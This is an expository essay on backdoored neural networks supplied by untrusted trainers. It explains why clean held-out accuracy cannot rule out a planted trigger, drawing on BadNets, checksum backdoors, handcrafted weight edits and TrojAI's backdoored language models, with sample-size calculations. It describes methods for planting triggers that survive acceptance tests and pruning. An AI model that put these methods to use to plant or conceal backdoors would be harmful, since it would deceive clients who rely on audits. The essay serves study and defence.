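# Why clean held-out accuracy cannot certify a model from an untrusted trainer

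## The client, the trainer and the backdoored model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. During training, an algorithm works through labelled examples and adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match the labels. Many organisations lack the hardware and expertise to train a large network, so they pay an outside trainer to do it. The trainer sends the client a file of weights, and the client has to decide whether to use it.

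The trainer may have put a backdoor in that file. A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a network and that appears only on inputs with a property they chose, called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a road-sign reader that classified ordinary stop signs about as well as a network without a backdoor, but usually classified a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed limit sign. A client might take the obvious precaution of keeping back some labelled examples and counting how many the delivered network gets right. The sign reader would pass this test because the signs in the client's photographs don't have the note on them.

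In 2017 the typical job was training an image classifier on rented cloud machines. *OVIG* (2026) describes a more recent version, in which a healthcare or finance company pays an infrastructure provider to train an openly available model further on the company's own data. The natural way for the company to audit the returned model is still to run it on benchmarks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-year programme of the US intelligence agencies' research arm that started from the same situation, in which a third party develops a model and a procurement office must validate it. The report also says that the programme's detection methods have so far found no coordinated attack in models from public repositories. This is only mildly reassuring, because those methods can miss backdoors, but the case for worry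 does rest on what a trainer could do rather than on a record of incidents.

### The acceptance rule

Gu and colleagues define the transaction as follows. The client chooses an architecture, meaning the number of layers, the size of each and the non-linear function between them, and sends it to the trainer along with the training data. The trainer returns weights. The client loads the weights into the architecture, runs the result on a held-out set of labelled examples that the trainer has never had, and accepts the model if

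accuracy on the held-out set ≥ a*

where a* is a target fixed beforehand. It can come from what the client already knows about the task or needs from the model. It can also come from a simpler model that the client trains in-house: if a basic scoring formula gets 91% of cases right, a bought network that does worse is not worth paying for. Or a contract can set it, which is the case Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, use as their example. Wherever the number comes from, it is a demand on average performance and contains nothing about unusual inputs.

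The client's control of the architecture rules out one easy attack. A trainer who could change the architecture could add a second network that detects only the trigger, and a final layer that overrides the main network's answer whenever the trigger is detected. A client who compares the delivered network definition with the one ordered will notice these additions, and Reese and colleagues largely set aside such architectural tampering for that reason. The trainer must therefore build the trigger recogniser into the layers the client specified, by setting only the weights.

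### What the trainer may do

Within that limit the trainer may do anything. The best-known method is to add mislabelled examples to the training data. Gu and colleagues did this to a network that reads handwritten digits. They copied randomly chosen training images, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy and, in one version of the attack, labelled each copy as the next digit up. Then they retrained the network on the enlarged set. It learned to read ordinary digits correctly and to answer with the next digit up when the pixel was bright. That corner is always dark in the original images, so no ordinary digit could trigger the backdoor by accident.

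The trainer may also change the training settings. In some of their attacks, Gu and colleagues had to change the learning rate and batch size to get training on the doctored data to converge.

The trainer may also leave the training data alone and edit the weights directly. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) did this in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* on four datasets and four architectures, and their triggers worked more than 96% of the time. For language models, Reese and colleagues describe computing the required weight change from only 15 clean samples and their doctored versions. So a client who audits the training data may find it clean and still learn little about the weights.

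The trainer can do all of this without seeing the held-out set. The held-out examples come from the same source as the training data, so a network that has properly learned the task will do well on both, and neither set contains the trigger. Keeping the held-out set secret still stops a lazy trainer from memorising the answers, which is a different kind of cheating.

### A bank buys a loan classifier

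*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The bank tests it on applications it has held back, finds it accurate and starts using it. But the company has built the classifier so that changing a few low-order digits of the requested amount forces an approval. To use invented figures, an applicant refused at 25,000 might be approved at 25,137. The company can now sell rejected applicants a "profile-cleaning" service.

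For this to work, the trigger must be rare by accident but easy to produce on purpose. A checksum meets both requirements, and Goldwasser and colleagues use one in their simplest construction. In terms of bits, the trainer divides the input into n groups and secretly decides, for each group, whether the number of ones must be odd or even. A given input satisfies all n conditions by chance with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a million for n = 20. Someone who knows the secret can make any input satisfy them by flipping at most one bit in each group. One further bit determines which answer the network gives.

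Triggers for customer data can be much cruder. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) covers triggers made by setting one, two or three fields to fixed values. An out-of-range value, such as an age of 200, never occurs in real records, so using it as a trigger doesn't reduce the model's accuracy on them. A field's most common value is less conspicuous, but it also appears in ordinary applications.

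### Measuring a backdoor, and measuring a check

In the notation of *CatBack* (2025), F is the classifier and T is the operation that adds the trigger. A backdoor works if F(T(x)) = y for ordinary inputs x, where y is the planted answer. In the bank's case, T rewrites the last digits of the amount and y is "approve".

Two numbers describe such a model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, trigger-free inputs that it classifies correctly, so 940 correct decisions on 1,000 normal applications make 94%. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that get the planted answer. If the company takes 200 applications that deserve refusal, alters the digits and sees 198 approvals, the rate is 99%. Including applications that deserve approval would inflate the rate, since the model would have approved those anyway. Some backdoors only make the model wrong, without planting a particular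 answer. For these, Liu and colleagues define the success rate as one minus the ratio of triggered accuracy to clean accuracy, so a fall from 90% to 9% counts as a success rate of 90%. Backdoors can also be unreliable. One that Liu and colleagues reproduced, a noise pattern added to spoken digits, worked 77% of the time.

The bank can measure clean accuracy at any time, but it cannot measure the attack success rate because it does not know T. Every acceptance check, meaning any test on the delivered model that takes far less compute than training it, has to be done without that rate.

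The tests the bank can run depend on its access. In black-box testing it submits applications and sees only the answers. In white-box testing it also has the weights, and can look for odd values or trace how an application passes through the layers. A tester who only submits applications will almost never trigger the checksum backdoor, but the extra machinery is visible to someone who inspects the network. In the transaction Gu and colleagues describe, the client receives the weights and can do both kinds of test. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) concerns customers who supply data and settings for a proprietary model but never receive the weights, so they can run only black-box tests.

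Random initialization complicates white-box testing. Training starts from random values, so two honest runs of the same recipe end in noticeably different weights, and the client has to distinguish signs of tampering from this normal variation. For the same reason, a reference model, which is a model the client trusts that was trained on the same task, will not match an honestly trained delivery weight for weight.

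Most checks give each model a suspicion score, and the client rejects models that score above a threshold the client picks. Suppose someone tries a check on three loan classifiers with backdoors, which score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and on two clean ones, which score 0.5 and 0.2. With the threshold at 0.55, the check flags two of the three backdoored models, a detection rate of 67%, and neither clean one, a false-alarm rate of zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises the detection rate to 100%, but it also raises the false-alarm rate to 50%, because the check now flags one of the two clean models.

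AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random honest one. The five classifiers form six such pairs, and the backdoored model scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. TrojAI first used cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. Reese and colleagues recount that early detectors often sorted models correctly but still scored badly, so teams spent their time adjusting the stated probabilities. The programme then made AUC its main metric. AUC suits a contest between detectors, but a bank checking a single model still has to choose a threshold, which AUC does not provide.

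### Planted behaviour and honest flaws

People can also provoke mistakes in an honestly trained network. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network that classified the original correctly now gets it wrong. For example, a loan classifier might rightly refuse an applicant but approve the same person when the stated age goes up by a year. Gu and colleagues treat such cases as bugs in a model that nobody sabotaged, whereas a trainer inserts a backdoor deliberately.

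A person who wants to fool an honestly trained sign reader has to search for a sticker pattern that the network happens to misread, whereas the trainer of a backdoored one can choose any pattern in advance, including an inconspicuous one. Goldwasser and colleagues add that their backdoors need far smaller changes to the input. For an input with d entries, natural adversarial examples require a change of size about √d, while their backdoors require about d^ε for a small ε. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, these sizes are 100 and about 2.5. A training method that yields no adversarial examples does not protect the client either, since a dishonest trainer can still plant a backdoor in a model that looks like the method's output.

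A tester who finds a small patch that changes a model's answer may not be able to tell whether it is a planted trigger or an adversarial example. A classifier that keeps confusing two categories because it was poorly trained also looks suspicious. Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout TrojAI. Although the test team trained its models to be as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as it reasonably could, the teams building detectors still had to filter out ordinary misclassifications. A bank that only wants to avoid bad loans may not care which kind of flaw it has found, but it needs to know if it wants to accuse its supplier.

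### Three claims a passed check could support

If the loan classifier passes some check, the bank might conclude that the model is accurate on ordinary applications. That accuracy is an average over the customers who normally apply, so the model could still make absurd decisions on applications that almost never occur.

A stronger claim is that the model has no backdoor of some known kind, such as one triggered when the requested amount ends in certain digits. To support it, the bank needs a low attack success rate for every trigger on a definite list, and this evidence covers only the triggers on the list.

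The strongest conclusion is that the model has no backdoor, because it covers every possible trigger, including rules over combinations of digits that no tester has thought of. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest about 2,048 groups for the checksum, which allows 2²⁰⁴⁸ secret patterns for a single way of grouping the bits, too many to try one by one. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar distinction between some simple properties of a finished model, which users can easily verify, and worst-case guarantees, which are hard to confirm.

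These claims differ in scope, and it also matters whom the evidence has to hold against. Here, to certify a model is to justify a bound on its harmful behaviour that holds even if the trainer knew which check the client would run. The standard is this strict because the trainer can prepare for the check. Researchers publish their checks, and an acceptance check by definition takes little compute, so a trainer can run it on the backdoored model before delivery and keep adjusting the model until it passes. An AUC of 0.95 on some collection of backdoored models shows that a check catches models like those, but their makers may never have tried to beat it.

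Liu and colleagues tested pruning from the positions of both client and trainer. As the client, they removed the neurons that stayed inactive on clean inputs, on the theory that these carried the backdoor, and the success rate of a face-recognition backdoor fell from 99% to zero. Then, as a trainer who knew the client would prune, they trained a network that used the same neurons for its normal and backdoor behaviour, and pruning no longer removed the backdoor. The first result therefore depended on a trainer who had not expected the defence. Pruning is a repair rather than an acceptance check, but an acceptance check can have the same weakness.

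The trainer may know that the bank will measure accuracy on held-out applications without knowing which ones. If the bank draws them at random from its ordinary business and uses them only after delivery, the trainer can reliably score well only by sending a model that is accurate on such applications. The held-out test can therefore certify the model's accuracy on ordinary applications, even if the trainer is hostile, with a margin of error that depends on how many applications the bank held out.

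## What a held-out accuracy test can rule out, in numbers

How tightly a certified accuracy on ordinary applications limits a backdoor depends on how often those applications happen to contain the trigger.

Imagine an honest twin of the delivered model, which gives the same answer on every input except those that carry the trigger. Let T be the set of triggered inputs, and P(T) the probability that an application from the bank's ordinary business falls in T. The accuracy of either model is a sum of two parts:

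accuracy = P(input outside T and answer right) + P(input in T and answer right)

The twins agree outside T, so the first part is the same for both. The second part can't be less than 0 or more than P(T). Subtracting one accuracy from the other therefore gives

|accuracy of the honest twin − accuracy of the backdoored model| ≤ P(T)

The gap reaches P(T) only if one twin is always right on triggered inputs and the other is always wrong. Suppose one road sign in 2,000 has a yellow note on it, and the honest reader gets 94% of those signs right while the backdoored one gets 4%. The backdoor then lowers overall accuracy by 0.045 percentage points, slightly less than the maximum of 0.05.

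For a well-chosen trigger, P(T) is practically zero. With the 20-group checksum, it is about one in a million, so the backdoor can change accuracy by at most 0.0001 percentage points. Goldwasser and colleagues show that triggered inputs must be rare under their definition of an undetectable backdoor, because if they made up a noticeable part of the client's data, the backdoored model would be noticeably less accurate.

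Likewise, if no example in the held-out set falls in T, the twins give identical answers on the whole set, and any statistic the bank computes from those answers is the same for both.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) build the inequality into their definition of a backdoor. Their attacker must produce a function that differs from the original on a random input with probability at most ε, but also differs on the trigger. They draw the trigger at random because an attacker who chose it, as the bank's trainer does, could too easily plant an undetectable backdoor.

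Training on doctored data can also change some of a model's ordinary answers, so real backdoored models rarely match honest ones exactly apart from the backdoor. The bank might hope to notice this side effect in the score, but whether it can depends on how small a change the score can reveal.

### The precision of a score

Suppose the classifier gets 94% of 10,000 held-out applications right. The standard error, which measures how much the score varies between random test sets, is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 10,000), or 0.24 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it is 94% ± 0.47 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many examples.

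Now suppose the contract promises 94%. If the bank rejected every score below 94%, it would turn away an honest model with a true accuracy of exactly 94% about half the time, through bad luck in the sample. It has to allow some margin below the target. Say it accepts a 5% false-alarm rate for models that truly reach 94%, and wants an 80% chance of rejecting a model whose true accuracy is 93.7%. The number of examples it needs is

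n = ((1.645 × √(0.94 × 0.06) + 0.84 × √(0.937 × 0.063)) / 0.003)² ≈ 39,000

where 1.645 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. The bank would then reject any score below about 93.8%. With only 10,000 examples and the same false-alarm rate, it would catch the 0.3-point shortfall about 35% of the time. Catching a shortfall of 0.1 points would take about 350,000 examples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends doing this kind of calculation, called power analysis, before running an evaluation, to find out whether the test set can settle the question at all.

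These figures assume that the examples are independent. Applications from the same household are not, because a model that misjudges one will probably misjudge the others. Language-model evaluations have a similar problem when testers sample several answers to the same question. According to *evalci* (2026), accounting for this repetition can more than triple the standard errors. If the bank's standard error tripled, its margin would grow from 0.47 to 1.4 points, and its estimate from 10,000 applications would be only as precise as one from about 1,100 independent applications.

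If the bank wants to compare the delivered model with another model rather than with a fixed number, it should run both on the same applications. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that paired comparisons have more statistical power than comparisons of separate averages. Only the applications that exactly one model gets right affect the difference. If these make up 2% of the total, about 14,000 applications are enough to detect a 0.3-point gap with the same error rates. With separate test sets, each model would need about 79,000. A detected gap might still come from run-to-run variation between honest models, which a larger test set does not remove.

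### The chance of meeting a trigger

If a trigger occurs by accident in one application out of 100,000, the probability that n random applications include at least one with the trigger is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ. This is about 9.5% for 10,000 applications, and reaching 95% takes about 300,000 applications.

| Held-out examples | 95% margin at 94% accuracy | Chance of including a 1-in-100,000 trigger | Effect of one extra error on the score |
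| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | ±1.47 points | 1% | 0.1 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.47 points | 9.5% | 0.01 points |
| 100,000 | ±0.15 points | 63% | 0.001 points |
| 300,000 | ±0.08 points | 95% | 0.0003 points |

Even if a triggered application turns up, the bank is unlikely to recognise it. A model with 94% accuracy makes about 600 errors on 10,000 applications, and the backdoor adds one more. A loan officer who reread all the errors would see the triggered application as one of many wrong approvals, and the last digits of the amount would not look odd. If the applicant deserved the loan anyway, the approval would not count as an error.

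A larger test set also doesn't increase the drop in accuracy expected from the backdoor. It includes more triggered applications, but each one counts for less, so the expected drop is still no more than P(T), here 0.001 percentage points. Detecting a drop that small against a fixed target would take about 3.5 billion labelled applications. A careful trainer would also choose a trigger rarer than one in 100,000. With the 20-group checksum, the bank would need about 3.1 million applications for a 95% chance of including at least one triggered application.

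*Refereed Learning* (2025) proves a related limit for a client that must choose between two models after hearing arguments from two provers, one of whom may be lying. A liar can claim that the worse model makes no errors, and a client with only random labelled examples cannot refute this until it draws an input that the model gets wrong. For some classes of functions, the client therefore needs at least c/η examples, where c is a constant and η is the extra error it will tolerate. The required sample becomes very large as η approaches zero, even if the other prover is honest.

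Access to the weights does not solve this sampling problem. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) covers trainers who plant a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training data. Kaneko proves that a client with the weights and as many labelled trigger observations as the trainer used can reconstruct the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. But the weights alone do not yield representative triggers, and a trainer can make triggers hard to find by choosing a sparse trigger distribution. In practice, Kaneko writes, trigger samples come from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from analysis after an incident. If a trainer had used 500 triggered applications and the trigger occurred in one of every 100,000, the bank would have to collect about 50 million ordinary applications to expect 500 triggered ones, and it still wouldn't know which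 ones they were.

### The rule of three

The bank will expect to see no cases of some failures. Suppose it checks whether the model approves large loans to people with no income, and finds none among 10,000 held-out applications. The true rate of such approvals may still be above zero.

If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent applications is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bank can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The limit is where

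(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 10,000 applications and no failures, the failure rate is below 0.03%, or about one in 3,300, at 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3.

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who claimed no deaths or complications in a series of more than 30 patients. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that did not occur in a trial. They can also apply it to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If only 200 of the bank's 10,000 applicants were over 70, a clean result among them bounds the failure rate for that group at 1.5%, fifty times the bound for all applicants.

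The derivation assumes that future applications come from the same source as the tested ones. If the mix changes, but no kind of application becomes more than k times as common as it was in the test, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of k. For example, if an advertising campaign doubled the share of some applicants, the bound would rise from 0.03% to 0.06%.

Someone who has bought the trigger changes the mix far more than an advertising campaign does. All of that person's applications contain the checksum, compared with about one in a million ordinary ones, so k is at least a million. Multiplying 0.03% by a million gives a bound of 30,000%, which rules out nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The rule is safer for surgeons in this respect, because patients don't try to cause complications.

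Suppose the bank receives 100,000 ordinary applications in a year. At a rate of 0.03%, it should expect no more than about 30 approvals of large loans to people with no income. If another 500 people with no income buy the "profile-cleaning" service and the trigger works 99% of the time, the bank approves 495 of them, even though the bound on ordinary applications may still be correct.

### What the test does catch

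The held-out test is still useful, because many bad models have nothing to do with backdoors. A trainer might stop training early to save money and deliver a model with 88% accuracy instead of the promised 94%. About 150 held-out applications are enough to catch this with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. If a labelling mistake made the model wrong on an extra 3% of applications, the bank would need about 500. The labels on the held-out set must come from a separate source, or the test will count the model's repeated mistakes as correct.

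The test also catches crude sabotage. Gu and colleagues discuss an earlier attack on a classifier trained jointly by many users. By poisoning 10% of the training data, an attacker could make the classifier misread a chosen class 99% of the time. Gu and colleagues expect that a validation set would expose the damage and that nobody would deploy the model.

Overall accuracy can still hide errors on a rare class of inputs. If a trainer ruins the model's answers for a type of loan that makes up 0.3% of applications, overall accuracy falls by less than 0.3 points, and a test on 10,000 examples will usually fail to detect the drop. But about 30 of those examples will be loans of that type, and a bank that counts them separately will see that the model gets nearly all of them wrong. The bank can count them separately because it knows which loans belong to the type. It could test for a backdoor with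 similarly few examples if it knew T.

Finally, the test exposes inflated accuracy claims. In the MIT lecture *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) describes a seller who asks $1,000,000 for a model that supposedly has 80% accuracy on a validation set. A buyer with 1,000 labelled examples of its own can check that figure to within about 2.5 percentage points.

The test works only if the buyer's examples are private and fresh. A secret set loses its value if, after a failed test, the buyer sends the trainer the examples the model got wrong and then reuses them to judge the corrected version.

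Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad model passes, even with new examples each time. In the 39,000-example test, a model with 93.7% accuracy has a 20% chance of passing. If the trainer can submit ten such models, each tested on a new set, there is an 89% chance that at least one passes. The client can reduce this risk by testing each model on more examples. About 88,000 would cut each one's chance of passing from 20% to 2%.

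### Proofs of accuracy

A client who knows that a model is 85% accurate may still wonder whether that is excellent for a hard problem or whether a competent trainer would have reached 95%. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) studies whether an untrusted trainer can prove to a client that a model is close to the best available, while the client uses much less data than it would need to train one itself.

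They call this PAC verification, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Let H be a class of models, such as all networks with a given architecture. The loss of a model is its probability of error on the client's data, and the client wants a model h with

loss(h) ≤ lowest loss in H + ε

The trainer, called the prover, exchanges messages with the client, called the verifier, who also draws random labelled examples. The verifier then either outputs a model or rejects. If the prover is honest, the verifier must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a model that satisfies the inequality. If the prover is dishonest, the probability of the verifier outputting a model that violates the inequality must be at most δ. This second condition must hold even if the prover has unlimited computing power, so a successful protocol certifies the model's accuracy.

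Estimating loss(h) is the easy half of the task. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of random samples strays from its true value, shows that on the order of 1/ε² examples are enough to estimate it within ε. A margin of one point at 95% confidence requires about 18,400 examples. This is more than the normal approximation requires at 94% accuracy, but the guarantee holds for any model that the trainer fixed before the client drew the examples. The number does not depend on how many weights the model has. If the client already knows that some model in H makes almost no errors, it only has to estimate loss(h).

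Otherwise the prover has to convince the client that no model in H does much better. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues explain how with a very simple class, which in the bank's case would be rules that approve everyone whose income is at or above some cutoff. Suppose 8% of all applicants earn less than 30,000 but would repay, and another 8% earn more than 40,000 but would default. A cutoff of 30,000 or more wrongly refuses the whole first group, and a lower cutoff wrongly approves the whole second group, so every cutoff has a loss of at least 8%. A rule that is 91% accurate is then at most one percentage point less accurate than the best cutoff. The trainer only has to name the two groups, and the bank can check their sizes on a small random sample.

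For a more complicated class that combines d cutoff rules, the client needs roughly √d examples to verify a model, whereas learning one takes roughly d. With d = 10,000, and ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 examples instead of 10,000. The guarantee is weaker, however, since the delivered model may have up to twice the lowest loss, plus ε. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues construct another class for which verifying takes about as many examples as learning. Shafer cites a later proof that verification for every class needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. This dimension can be very large for a modern network.

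In another of their protocols, the client needs answers to specific questions that random examples don't supply, so it asks the prover. It mixes in questions whose answers it already knows from its own data, and the prover can't tell which those are. A prover who lies often enough to matter will probably get caught.

PAC verification protocols test the model on the client's data, so they would reject a poor model even if it came with a valid cryptographic proof that the trainer carried out the computation as promised. A trainer could produce such a model and proof by running the agreed algorithm faithfully on skewed data. Goldwasser and colleagues show that proofs of the computation can also miss a backdoor, since the trainer can plant one by tampering only with the random numbers the algorithm uses.

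PAC verification doesn't exclude a backdoor either. A trainer can honestly find a model whose loss is within ε/2 of the lowest in H and then add a backdoor with P(T) below ε/2. The inequality on T implies that the altered model's loss is still within ε of the lowest. This meets the protocol's accuracy requirement, so a verifier that accepts the model has made no mistake.

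## How little accuracy a backdoor costs

P(T) limits only the accuracy lost on triggered inputs. If the backdoor also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by several points, the bank's held-out test could detect the drop. In most of the experiments by Gu and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues, accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by about a point or less, and some backdoored networks scored higher than the clean ones. A few lost between three and seven points.

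### Why one network can do both tasks

If a trainer poisons the data as Gu and colleagues did, adding p altered copies for every original image, training minimises

(clean loss + p × triggered loss) / (1 + p)

where the clean loss is the average error penalty on the originals and the triggered loss is the average on the altered copies. With p = 0.1, the altered copies make up one eleventh of the examples. Training has to trade one loss against the other only if no setting of the weights makes both small.

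The losses conflict when inputs that look alike carry different labels. A stop sign with a yellow note on it looks different from one without, so a network can learn a separate answer for each. But the losses can conflict if the trigger also appears in ordinary images. Hong and colleagues used a white square in the corner of the picture as one of their triggers, but switched to a blue square for a set of house-number photographs because some already had white corners. If 0.5% of the ordinary photographs had a white corner, a network that gave the planted answer to all of them would lose up to half a percentage point of accuracy.

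An attacker faces a similar choice with trigger phrases for language models. According to Reese and colleagues, a common phrase attracts less notice than a string of random words, but people who type it innocently also set off the backdoor.

A trainer can limit the side effects by making the trigger narrower. In TrojAI, the test team often wanted a trigger to work on only one class of image, so it also put the patch on images from other classes and left their labels correct. The network had to learn a combination, such as a particular road sign with a red patch, because the patch alone no longer predicted the planted answer.

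The network also needs enough capacity to store the extra rule. Reese and colleagues include a study that measures capacity by treating each unit in a layer as on when its output is positive and off otherwise. A layer of eight units then has 2⁸, or 256, possible on/off patterns. A network that only has to sort inputs into two classes may use few of them, which leaves room for the extra rule.

The study tested this measure on small networks that separate blue dots from orange ones on a plane. Planting a trigger region among the blue dots changed how fully the network used its patterns for each colour, and the change roughly doubled when the region was 2.25 times as large. With dots arranged in spirals, which are harder to separate, the network had less spare capacity, and the change was smaller than the variation from retraining alone. These are toy networks, but the programme as a whole similarly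 concluded that very large networks doing simple tasks offered many more opportunities to hide a backdoor.

Hong and colleagues found that disturbing a single filter in an ordinary image classifier also usually lowers accuracy only slightly. A filter is a small set of weights that responds to one visual pattern. When they disturbed a network's filters one at a time, accuracy fell by less than 5% for about 90% of them.

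One network can hold many backdoors. Reese and colleagues describe a competition built around a single ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, that had sixteen backdoors. The four triggered by small patches worked 92% to 98% of the time, and the four triggered by a texture over the whole image worked 82% to 100% of the time. The other eight were triggered by everyday objects, such as a fork or a chair, and worked only 18% to 43% of the time. The network may have learned these triggers less well because these objects also appear in ordinary photographs with other labels.

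Gu and colleagues found parts of their backdoored networks that dealt only with the trigger. The digit reader had filters in its first layer that responded to the bright pixels in the corner. In the sign reader, three groups of neurons in a late layer became active only when the sticker was present, and the sticker did not affect the other neurons in that layer. This separation helps explain why the backdoor changes answers to ordinary inputs so little.

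In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) use the trigger's control over the answer to test tools that score how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. They retrain a normal classifier on poisoned images so that they know which pixels should score highly, and then check whether the tools find them.

### Handwritten digits and road signs

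Gu and colleagues ran their digit experiments on MNIST, a standard set of small grey images, using a network with two convolutional layers that classified 99.5% of the digits correctly. In one series, they trained 90 backdoored versions, one for each possible misreading of one digit as another. The error rate on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the clean network's, and in some versions it was 0.05 points lower. The backdoored networks failed to give the planted answer on at most 0.09% of digits carrying the trigger.

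The version that raised its answer by one on every triggered digit had a harder second task, because it still had to recognise the digit before giving the wrong answer. It misclassified 0.48% of ordinary digits, against 0.50% for the clean network, a difference of two images in a test set of 10,000. The backdoor worked on more than 99% of triggered digits.

In a harder task, the clean network had to find road signs in photographs taken from a car and sort them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Its average accuracy was 90.0%. Gu and colleagues tried three stickers, each about the size of a Post-it note, that made a backdoored network read stop signs as speed limits. They also trained a network to give a random wrong answer to any sign with a yellow square on it.

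| Backdoor | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed limit signs | Triggered signs misread as intended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Yellow square, random wrong answer | 86.4% | 83.2% | 98.7% |

Gu and colleagues say a backdoor lowers accuracy on clean images by less than one point. That is correct for the flower and for the yellow square that made the network read stop signs as speed limits, but the bomb backdoor lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and the random-answer backdoor by 3.6. Putting a yellow square on signs also lowered the clean network's accuracy from 90% to 82%, so part of the sticker's effect doesn't come from a backdoor.

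The loss was larger on speed limit signs than the averages suggest. In the network backdoored with the bomb sticker, accuracy on these signs fell by 12 points, while accuracy on stop signs fell by only 1.3 points and accuracy on warning signs rose slightly. A client who knew that 88.3% was normal for speed limit signs would need about 55 of them to detect a fall to 76.3%, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. Detecting the smaller fall with the plain yellow square would take about 245. Measuring accuracy for each class is therefore worth doing, although a loss on one class may just as well come from poor training.

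### Language models

A client who outsources the training of a language model typically tests the result on benchmarks. A common one, MMLU, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. At a score of 60%, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so the client could detect a fall of about one point from a known score with the same false-alarm rate and power.

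In one TrojAI round, the test team planted backdoors by fine-tuning language models on data in which 1% or 2% of the examples were altered. Reese and colleagues report that the team admitted a backdoored model only if it scored above 38% on MMLU and each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. A model can therefore have a very reliable backdoor and still keep some general knowledge. But the rule doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses when the backdoor is added. Guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so 38% is a low threshold, and a model could lose many points in fine-tuning and still be admitted.

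The question-answering round gives a closer comparison. Models had to pick the answer out of a passage and were scored by F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Models in the main collection scored above 0.75 on clean questions and also on triggered ones, where F1 was measured against the planted answers. The team later collected models with weaker backdoors, most of which scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on triggered questions. The two groups had similar clean scores, with only a few more low scorers among the weak backdoors. This is partly because both groups had to reach 0.75 on clean questions, but among models that pass such a test, the clean score still indicates little about how strong a backdoor is.

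Some planted behaviour can appear alongside a correct answer. In a later set of TrojAI models, the trigger made the model answer the user's question correctly and then advertise a made-up product. A benchmark that grades only the answer could mark such a response correct, even if a question happened to contain the trigger.

Language models also seem to lose little performance when a backdoor is edited directly into their weights. Reese and colleagues summarise tests of BadEdit, which plants a backdoor by changing selected weights, on GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The edited models' losses on clean classification and text-generation tasks were negligible, and the triggers often worked almost every time. Both models are small and old by current standards. If the losses are small because the models have spare capacity, larger models should absorb a backdoor at least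 as easily, though a result on GPT-J doesn't prove that.

### Where accuracy does fall

Altering too many training examples can lower a model's accuracy. Gu and colleagues found that altering a larger share of the images in their digit data made the backdoor more reliable but increased the error rate on ordinary digits. The attack already succeeded when altered images made up 10% of the training set, so a trainer had little reason to add many more.

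A trainer can plant a backdoor with even fewer images by editing the weights. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, Hong and colleagues found that poisoning needed at least 1,000 altered training images to work about as well as their edits did with 50 sample images.

Hong and colleagues compared the two methods on several networks. They made the poisoned versions by altering 5% to 20% of the training images. They made the edited versions by finding parts of a trained network that contributed little to ordinary accuracy and changing the weights so that those parts responded to the trigger. The ranges below cover different trigger patterns.

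| Network and task | Before | After poisoning | After editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 97% | 97% | 94–95% |
| Fully connected, house numbers | 81% | 74–83% | 80–81% |
| Convolutional, house numbers | 89% | 89% | 86–88% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 92% | 91% | 91% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Inception-ResNet, faces | 98% | 98% | 99% |

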